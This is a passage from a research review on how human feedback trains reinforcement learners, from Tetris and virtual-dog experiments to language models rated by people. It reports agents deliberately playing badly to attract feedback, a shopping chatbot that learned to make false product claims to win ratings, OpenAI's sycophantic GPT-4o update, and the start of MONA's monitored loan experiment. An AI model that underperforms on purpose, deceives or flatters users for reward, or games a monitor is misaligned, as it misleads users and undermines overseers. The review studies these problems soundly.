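Feedback often declines during training, as it did with Cobot's users and the people who taught TAMER to play Tetris. In the rooms task, there were 54 cases in which a worker trained the dog more than once, and in 70% of these the worker gave less feedback as they went on. Peng and colleagues had expected people to tire, but they also found signs that people were testing the dog. In 90% of the cases where trainers went from punishing mistakes to giving hardly any feedback, the dog had already learned the command. Tiredness may still have contributed, because by the time the dog has learned the command, the trainer has been watching it for a while.

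How much people respond also depends on what the designer asks for. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues told Tetris trainers to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In a second experiment, they told trainers to respond if they felt it was necessary, and those trainers gave less feedback. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, people who gave advice responded almost twice as often as those who could only evaluate, so some trainers may be silent only because they want to say something other than an evaluation.

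Knox and colleagues also suspected that people who know they are teaching might stop giving feedback once the agent seemed good enough. They told 27 people they were training an agent and 30 people they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well.

### Misbehaving to get attention

Knox and colleagues' second experiment, with 79 people, tested whether a learner can get more feedback by playing worse. One group trained an ordinary TAMER agent. In another group, the agent became more likely to choose a poor move when the trainer had responded less in the last few turns. In a third, the agent chose poor moves just as often, but on a schedule taken from someone else's session, so the trainer's own silence did not affect when it chose them.

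Across all participants, misbehaviour did not significantly increase feedback. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, because a bad move is hard to notice when the agent always plays badly. In this subset, agents that reacted to silence got more feedback than ordinary ones, but the groups had only 10 and 16 people and the difference was just short of significance (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues present misbehaviour as a way to increase feedback, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

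The harm from deliberate mistakes is better established. In both groups with misbehaving agents, the trained agents played significantly worse than those in the ordinary group. They were tested after training with the deliberate mistakes switched off, so they had learned less. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves teaches an agent to tell poor moves from mediocre ones, when it needs to tell the best move from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. On a physical robot, deliberate mistakes could also cause damage.

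### Showing the trainer what the agent knows

A learner can also be designed to draw the trainer's attention without playing badly. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), added a bar chart to the Tetris screen. It showed either the agent's uncertainty about its moves or the number of lines it had cleared in each game. The 51 trainers could return as often as they liked for a week.

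| | No chart | Uncertainty | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Feedback, compared with no chart | – | 390% more | 165% more |
| Moves watched, compared with no chart | – | 274% more | 565% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

The differences in lines cleared were not significant, so the performance chart may not have affected learning. But the group that gave the most feedback had the lowest score, which is a reason to be cautious about using the amount of feedback to measure success. Trainers who saw the chart gave less than half as much feedback per move as those who didn't, but more in total because they stayed much longer.

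Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". The agent counted itself as uncertain when the board looked unlike any board on which it had received feedback, so any key press lowered the uncertainty bar, even if the judgement was wrong. Trainers could keep the bar low by responding to everything, including positions from which the agent had little to learn.

*A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) used the learner's pace instead. In the same kind of rooms task, a virtual dog calculated how likely each of four steps was to be the right one. It took a step every 0.5 seconds when one was certain by this calculation, about every 1.8 seconds when two were equally likely, and every 2 seconds when all four were. Sixty workers trained dogs that either varied their pace in this way or took a step at a constant interval of 0.5 or 2 seconds.

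The adaptive dog needed fewer steps than the fast one and less time than the slow one, and the three dogs did not differ significantly in how often they learned the command. People responded to a larger share of the adaptive dog's steps when it was moving slowly. They had more time to do so, and one participant said the slower pace gave them "time to decide whether to reward or punish". The dog was also more likely to make mistakes when it was unsure, which would attract feedback at any speed.

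Slowing down does less harm than misbehaving, because the dog still takes the step it estimates to be best. But of the participants who had a preference, 73% preferred the constant speed, mainly because that dog was easier to predict or control. Peng and colleagues told some participants in advance that the dog's behaviour would depend on how confident it was. These people gave significantly more feedback, but their dogs learned about as well as the other dogs.

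## Do people who compare or rate whole clips add up rewards step by step?

A person who compares two finished clips doesn't have to press a key at the right moment, and the learner doesn't have to guess what silence means. But the learner still needs a reward for each step, which a choice between clips doesn't supply. The usual method assumes that people choose the clip whose step rewards add up to more. When researchers tested this assumption on 50 people, a model that also accounts for where each clip leads predicted their choices better.

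### How a choice becomes a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair.

The program predicts a reward for every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these predictions over the two clips, it assumes that

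P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The program adjusts its step rewards until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the predicted rewards over time.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. They did not discount rewards within a clip, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens.

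The method made human feedback practical for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Each comparison took three to five seconds, each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time in total, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

However, the formula still relies on the one-step assumption. People judge whole clips, but the formula assumes that they have a score in mind for each step and add those scores up. It also assumes that their judgment doesn't depend on what happened before the clip or would happen after it.

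### Two clips with the same sum

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. For a single step, regret is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where the star means the agent acts perfectly from then on. This is the advantage with its sign reversed, but it compares the step with perfect behaviour, while COACH compares it with the learner's usual behaviour.

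If nothing in the task depends on chance, the regrets of the steps in a clip add up to

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)].

The probability of a choice follows the same S-shaped formula as before, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in reward.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Two clips both start with the robot five steps from the door. In one it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps into a dead end and will have to come back.

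| | Towards the door | Into the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the starting position | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the final position | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, while the regret model predicts that about 98% choose the clip in which the robot approaches the door. The same problem arises in chess, football and any other task where the reward stays constant until the end.

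The two models agree if both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over, because there is then nothing after the clips left to consider. This again assumes that nothing depends on chance. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human choices between whole attempts, not short clips, although this makes it harder to work out which steps mattered.

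The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. If a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning, the summed-reward model rates the clip higher because of the prize, while the regret model rates it lower because buying the ticket was a bad decision regardless of the outcome.

Knox and colleagues also showed that choices based on sums can leave out information the learner needs. If every step in the example earned +1 instead of −1, both sums would be +2, and someone who compares sums would answer as before. But the robot should now stay away from the door for as long as possible. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the larger sum. Choices based on regret would change in the example, because walking through the door would now be a mistake. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based choices always reveal the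 best behaviour. The proof is a reason to want people to choose by regret, but it doesn't show whether they do.

### What 50 people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, coins added 1 dollar, and roadblocks subtracted 1. Participants learned these values and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips.

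The researchers removed people who did badly on questions about the task or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The table shows each model's average prediction error on answers that weren't used to fit it, and the typical probability corresponding to that error.

| Model | Error (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
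|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the error is unavoidable, because no model of this form can do better than guessing on pairs that people judged to be equal.

A second analysis is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact formula. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of clips whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, and people still tended to choose the clip that had improved the van's position more. The rank correlation was about 0.3. People therefore took account of where the van started and ended, not just the dollars it collected on the way.

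Knox and colleagues then used the answers to train the van. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did, though the regret model usually still did slightly better. More data can thus make up for a poor model of the person, at least in this task. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the van trained with that model did worse than one that moved at random.

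*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar observation from a much smaller study. Five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. Regret may not explain this either, since people may care about things the programmed reward leaves out.

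The delivery task can't show whether people judge decisions or their results. Nothing in it happened by chance, so a good decision always led to a good position. Participants also knew the exact value of every object, but people who train a real robot usually don't know this.

### What do people expect to happen after the clip?

The regret model assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends, but a person who doubts the robot's abilities may imagine something else. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy therefore add the rewards in the clip to the reward the person believes will follow. In *SP3O* (2026), Assmus, Zhang and Ying point out that people may not know what perfect behaviour looks like, and assume instead that people expect the agent to carry on roughly as it does now. That seems easier, because people only have to extrapolate from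 what they have just watched, but Assmus and colleagues offer it as an assumption for their algorithm, not as a finding about people.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such expectations matter. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair the car drove legally along the same road, but in one clip it saved time in a way that could be very dangerous if it made a mistake. Before comparing the clips, one group watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

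People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had seen safe driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Dandekar and colleagues collected data from 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. The video may also have made people warier of risky driving in general, though their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car's abilities.

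If people do judge a clip by what they think the agent can do, a wrong impression of the agent can distort their choices. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a grid with cliffs, where the agent took a random step some of the time and the judge assumed a certain rate of random steps:

| Agent's random steps | Average return if the judge assumes none | Average return if the judge assumes the true rate |
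|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

A judge who thinks a clumsy agent is perfect recommends the short route along the cliff, and the agent falls off. At 10%, however, the overconfident judge gave better advice than the accurate one, so accurate beliefs help only in the harder cases. The researchers recommend showing people typical recent behaviour before asking for comparisons. They also warn that a company could influence the answers by showing only flattering clips.

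### When an advantage passes for a reward

Many systems built on the summed-reward model work well, which is surprising if people don't choose that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The summed-reward and regret models both add up one number per step. If people choose by regret, the numbers that best fit their choices are advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. An algorithm that assumes summed rewards learns these same numbers but treats them as rewards.

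In the example with the door, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. A learner that adds these up still goes to the door, since any detour lowers its total. In general, the best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so the learner gets the highest possible return, 0, by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. Unlike the action values in the first section, exact advantages can be added up without counting the future several times, because subtracting the value of the situation removes everything the learner could already expect.

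The learner has only an estimate of the reward, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the constant added to every step. Suppose the program happens to add 1.5. A step towards the door now scores +1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, which can keep the learner from finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the learner instead tries to end the task, even when the best policy would be to keep going.

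Knox and colleagues checked this with simulated choices in 90 small grid tasks. They compared a learner that added up the numbers with one that always took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which learner would do better, and in the other two, both were near-optimal. Mistaking an advantage for a reward is therefore usually harmless in such tasks.

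Letting clips run on after the task has ended, with steps on which nothing happens and the reward is 0, partly solves this problem. Comparisons with these empty steps help to determine the constant. In the simulations, they moved the best action's score closer to 0, though not all the way. If people really do choose by regret, a simpler solution is to take the action with the highest score, without adding up scores across steps. That learner is myopic, like TAMER, and adding the same constant to every action's score can't change its choice.

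The mistake can even speed up learning, because an advantage shows immediately whether a step was right. In the simulations, Q-learning needed less practice with the learned advantages than with the task's true rewards. This may be why Christiano and colleagues' agents sometimes did better with human comparisons than with the real reward. They too attributed the result to more helpful step-by-step rewards. But they had fixed the length of their tasks, so an agent couldn't gain by prolonging or shortening them. Their success doesn't show that the method is safe in a task that ends at a goal.

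### Changing the people instead of the model

An engineer who prefers a particular model could also try to make people follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this with the delivery van. They tried to change how people turned their goal for the van into choices between clips, not the goal itself.

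In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. In another, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose between clips, with ten people in each group. They later repeated the training with new participants, who then judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship.

Finally, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to add up rewards, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage people to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each version had nine participants.

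| Method | Moved choices towards summed reward? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Showing people the quantity is useful mainly as a demonstration, because a designer who could calculate it would already have the reward function. Training is more practical, but regret is hard to calculate, and people trained to calculate it reported more trouble concentrating on the new game. They also had less room to improve. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the summed-reward model fitted the choices of people trained to add up rewards. This supports the 2022 finding in a second game, although the groups were small.

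The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They treat every choice as a separate observation, but in the training and question experiments the choices came from only nine or ten people per group. One unusual participant could shift a result noticeably.

Every method in the table except one improved the learned behaviour, which is what matters most to an engineer. The exception was training people to add up rewards in the original game. Their choices followed the summed-reward model more closely, but a learner that assumed this model did worse with these choices than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that such choices leave out. So getting people to conform to an algorithm's assumption helps only if the resulting choices are informative.

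A last experiment added chance to the original task. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another one at random, so a sensible decision could have a bad result. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people focus on results. It didn't do so significantly, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret, which measures the quality of decisions. Each group had ten people and nobody intended this effect, so it remains unclear whether people naturally judge decisions or results.

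### Rating one clip at a time

People can say that two clips are both bad if they rate each one separately, but not if they only compare them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate 100 clips in one or both of two simulated tasks, a robot arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged robot that hops. Participants could choose how many levels their scale had, and used between 4 and 12.

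The algorithm, R4, turns the ratings into step rewards as follows:

1. It takes one clip from each level of a person's scale.
2. It predicts a reward for each step and adds these up, counting later steps for less.
3. It ranks the clips by their sums and compares the ranks with the ratings.
4. It adjusts the step rewards to reduce the average squared difference.

For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the program ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

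Agents trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than agents trained with an earlier rating method, which needs fixed boundaries between rating levels. Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

These results don't show that people add up rewards when they rate a clip. R4 assumes that they do, since each level of the scale has to correspond to a range of sums. But participants often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same total under the task's programmed reward. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the programmed reward misses. It could equally mean that people considered where the movement was heading, or that they were inconsistent. R4's good performance doesn't settle the question, because a learner can do well even when it treats advantages as rewards.

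R4 also uses only the order of the rating levels. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the ranking of equally long clips, so in tasks that end at a goal, the ratings have the same problem as comparisons.

Raters may also become stricter as the learner improves, as some live trainers do. Kharyal and colleagues designed a version of R4 for this. It distinguishes several levels of poor behaviour at first and merges them later. They tested it only with simulated ratings. The eight participants rated a fixed collection of clips, so they had no improving learner to adapt to.

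Other researchers have tried to collect more judgements in the same time. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people compare groups of similar clips at once. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs. The method still assumes that people choose by expected return, and if that assumption is wrong, collecting more answers won't correct it.

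*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* suggests that people might include what they expect to happen next when they rate a clip, as well as when they compare clips. Kharyal and colleagues have published their participants' ratings, so researchers could begin to test this by checking whether clips with equal total reward got higher ratings when they ended in a better position.

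## What do the findings mean for language models trained on human ratings?

People who rate a chatbot usually judge a whole answer at a time, much like the people who judged whole clips of a robot. They don't have to time a key press, but they still have to predict what the answer will lead to. Experiments with language models show that these predictions can be badly wrong, because raters base them partly on the answer itself. When people react during a chat instead, they are often reacting to more than the latest message. Most of the other findings from the dog and grid experiments haven't been tested on language models.

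### One score for a whole answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request (the prompt), and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model uses the same S-shaped formula as for clips, but gives each answer a single score instead of adding up a score for every step. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often supply the reward instead.

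*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains that in the standard set-up, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. The other tokens get nothing except a small penalty if the model strays too far from its original behaviour. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), designers usually set the discount factor γ to 1 so that every token counts as part of the same action. If a 200-token answer scores 0.8, the return is 0.8 at every token. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first token would be only 0.8 × 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.11.

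In the maze experiments, γ = 1 worked very badly because the robot could keep collecting praise forever. A language model trained on human ratings gets one score per answer, so it can't collect more rewards by making the answer longer. Many methods also treat each prompt as independent of the others, according to a 2026 statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Over a whole conversation, such a learner is therefore as myopic as TAMER, because it looks for the best answer now and ignores how that answer affects the next turn.

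A common variant compares several answers to the same prompt. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, describe the calculation:

advantage of an answer = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token of the best answer gets +1.34, even if one of its sentences is false. The average of the four scores shows how well the model currently does on this prompt, so the algorithm itself compares each answer with the model's usual behaviour, a comparison that COACH leaves to the trainer.

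Some methods divide the credit more finely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED, which uses the reward model's internal numbers to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. RED worked better than giving every token equal credit, but it depends on what the reward model has learned, so its division is a guess if raters never indicated which sentence they disliked. Fine-Grained RLHF, described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), collects human feedback on the relevance, factual accuracy and completeness of separate segments.

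### Which assumptions are left?

Rating finished answers removes one of the four assumptions behind a one-step reward, that feedback must be immediate. A rater can think for five minutes and the program can still match the rating to the right answer. The score also has to include later consequences instead of ignoring them, because the learner's training doesn't account for anything beyond the answer.

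Training on human ratings still assumes that the same behaviour always earns the same feedback, but this assumption is safer when raters compare two answers. If raters become stricter as a chatbot improves, they presumably mark down both answers by about the same amount, so their choice stays the same. When they judge a single answer, stricter raters may withhold a thumbs-up they would have given earlier.

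Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, provide some indirect evidence on whether raters' standards shift. They improved Meta's character chatbots over 15 versions and trained new reward models along the way. A reward model trained on choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. This was probably because the conversations and answers had changed, rather than because the annotators had got used to better answers. A later reward model, trained on all four batches, predicted 74.2% of choices in both the first batch and the last, which would be hard if annotators had reversed their standards, unless the model could tell the batches apart by their style.

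A direct test would show raters good or bad earlier answers and then the same new one, as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their three dogs. Nobody appears to have run it with a chatbot. The evidence for the main findings now looks like this:

| Finding with dogs, robots or grids | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|
| Feedback can reach the wrong action | Tested with simulated users, and seen in real users' reactions |
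| People judge behaviour by where it leads | Tested: people misjudge this when the chatbot misinforms them |
| Feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour | Not tested directly |
| Praise can create positive cycles | Inferred: one score per answer prevents them, but adding up a score for every message could bring them back |

### Ratings given before the consequences are known

Knox and Stone could reasonably assume that their Tetris trainers looked ahead, because the trainers saw the same board as the agent. But someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy may know only what the chatbot tells them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a customer gives the rating before seeing the product.

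Their simulated shop offered three products at a time, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers measured how much a purchase really benefited the customer:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough therefore scored 0.8.

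A large language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, it judged right after the conversation. In the other, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the researchers first simulated the purchase and showed the model whether the product met the customer's needs.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the RLHS chatbot correctly answered that none in the shop did.

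Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. The participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated their satisfaction again. Those who had bought something could also return it.

| Average | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
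|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who trains on human ratings. The two chatbots differed greatly in honesty, yet people were about equally satisfied with both until they saw the product. A reward model trained on those first ratings would have had no basis for scoring the honest chatbot higher.

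A language model made the training judgements, so the study doesn't show that human raters would have trained the chatbot to be dishonest. Participants also chose from a few fixed questions and received answers written in advance. In a real shop, they might have asked for proof or looked up the television.

Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome comes from a program that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims about what the television can do. The program may be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't make it more wrong by exaggerating. An immediate rating, by contrast, depends on what the customer believes after reading the answer, so the chatbot can raise it with a false promise.

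The training also had some effect outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate judgements and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rose slightly from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate judgements and fell slightly to 0.667 with hindsight.

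### What a thumbs-up is for

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

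OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This fits the shopping study, but it is a company's early diagnosis, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone. A small trial before the launch did not reveal the problem, because the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

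*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied only the signal. Users of Meta's chatbot could put a heart on a message, and did so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, gave it different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the resulting chatbots.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
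|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues trace this to how people use hearts. Users often give one to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

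This is the old problem of matching feedback to the right action. Someone who has had twenty minutes of good advice may put a heart on the last message as thanks for all of it, but the reward model links the heart only to the farewell. This may be worse when the learner is myopic across turns, because it gets the predicted heart now and loses nothing when the conversation ends. Adding up hearts over a whole conversation would remove this incentive to end early, but might teach the chatbot to keep people talking.

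Han and colleagues also counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although users give hearts to very few messages. People rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes scored justified refusals as bad answers. Filtering out such examples hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, had similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. They found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and then rewarded the concrete answer it led to. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore preferred long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the model's predictions reflected their satisfaction with earlier turns. The researchers don't say how often each of these happened. They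 decided not to use the predictions as a direct reward, and used them only to help choose good answers as training examples.

### Corrections and thanks in the next message

Most users never press a rating button, but many give feedback in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. People training dogs and robots live mostly gave praise, but the two results are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues counted rephrased questions and requests for more detail as negative feedback, and satisfied users may leave without commenting.

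People also correct language models that carry out longer tasks with tools. *PersonaForge* (2026) found explicit error reports in 38.7% of sessions with several user turns. It identified corrections by searching for a list of typical words, so it may have missed polite ones and counted some messages that weren't corrections.

Finding the feedback automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that were feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correct. Human labellers agreed with each other fairly well, so much of the error came from GPT-4o-mini.

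The researchers then used feedback from each collection to train two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral. One method encouraged answers that had received praise and discouraged answers that had received criticism. The others had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the models to imitate, with or without seeing the user's complaint. These are the results for WildChat, where higher scores are better:

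| Training | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, long questions | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, long questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

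The complaints helped on short questions but hurt on long and detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those questions less closely. Praise and criticism alone did little for Vicuna and were always worse than copying a stronger model's answers to random prompts.

The users who complained may also not have been judging the first answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the user asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user is telling the chatbot what to do next, much as people told Sophie what to pick up by rewarding the empty bowl. The plot may have been a good response to the original request. If a program treats the new request as punishment, it penalises the answer for lacking something the user hadn't yet mentioned.

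Praise can be a good or a bad signal depending on who uses the chatbot. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It found clear improvements from training on users' written feedback together with their earlier conversations, especially on measures of how well the model served each individual user. Measuring results for individuals may partly explain the improvement, because a wish that is noise for the average user can be useful information about the person who expressed it.

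Zhao and colleagues tested whether it matters which turn gets the credit. They trained language models to handle customer service requests, in which the agent may send messages and use several tools before the customer replies. An automatic check showed whether the request had succeeded. They also scored each customer reply as +1 if the customer confirmed something, gave requested information or closed the conversation, and as −1 if the customer asked for clarification, challenged the solution or changed their mind.

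They credited each customer reply to everything the agent had done since the customer's previous message. Suppose four attempts at the same request get the reactions +1, +1, +1 and −1 at one point. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The program adds half of each attempt's number to its advantage from the final result. An agent that confuses the customer and then recovers therefore still gets credit for its success, but less for the confusing part.

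Training on reactions to individual turns as well as the final result, rather than the final result alone, raised average success across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. Most of the gain came from telecom support, and some retail tasks got worse. In a single further run, the gain disappeared when the reactions were shifted by one turn or randomly labeled positive or negative. This is good evidence that feedback has to be matched to the right turn.

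The customers, however, were simulated by a program that also produced a hidden label for each reaction, so no one had to interpret replies such as "hm, okay". Real users can also refer to something from several messages ago, but Liu and colleagues credited all feedback to the latest answer, which they acknowledge is sometimes wrong.

### Approving one step at a time

A rater can also judge each step in a long chain of reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked the steps of mathematical solutions as correct or not, up to the first error. Unlike a single score for the whole solution, these marks show where it goes wrong.

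But a mark for correctness isn't a one-step reward. If each correct step earned +1 and the learner added up the marks, a five-step proof would earn 5, and the same proof with three true but useless remarks would earn 8. One solution is to multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so a remark that is certainly true doesn't change the score. Another is to use the mark only to choose the current step, as TAMER uses praise. Even then, a model can write true statements forever without getting closer to the answer, because a correct step isn't always useful.

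In MONA, the myopic training method described earlier, the overseer judges how much each step will help later. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Knox and MacGlashan as evidence that human feedback often contains such foresight. But unlike most live trainers, MONA's overseer has to judge before the outcome is known.

Their loan experiment shows why. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

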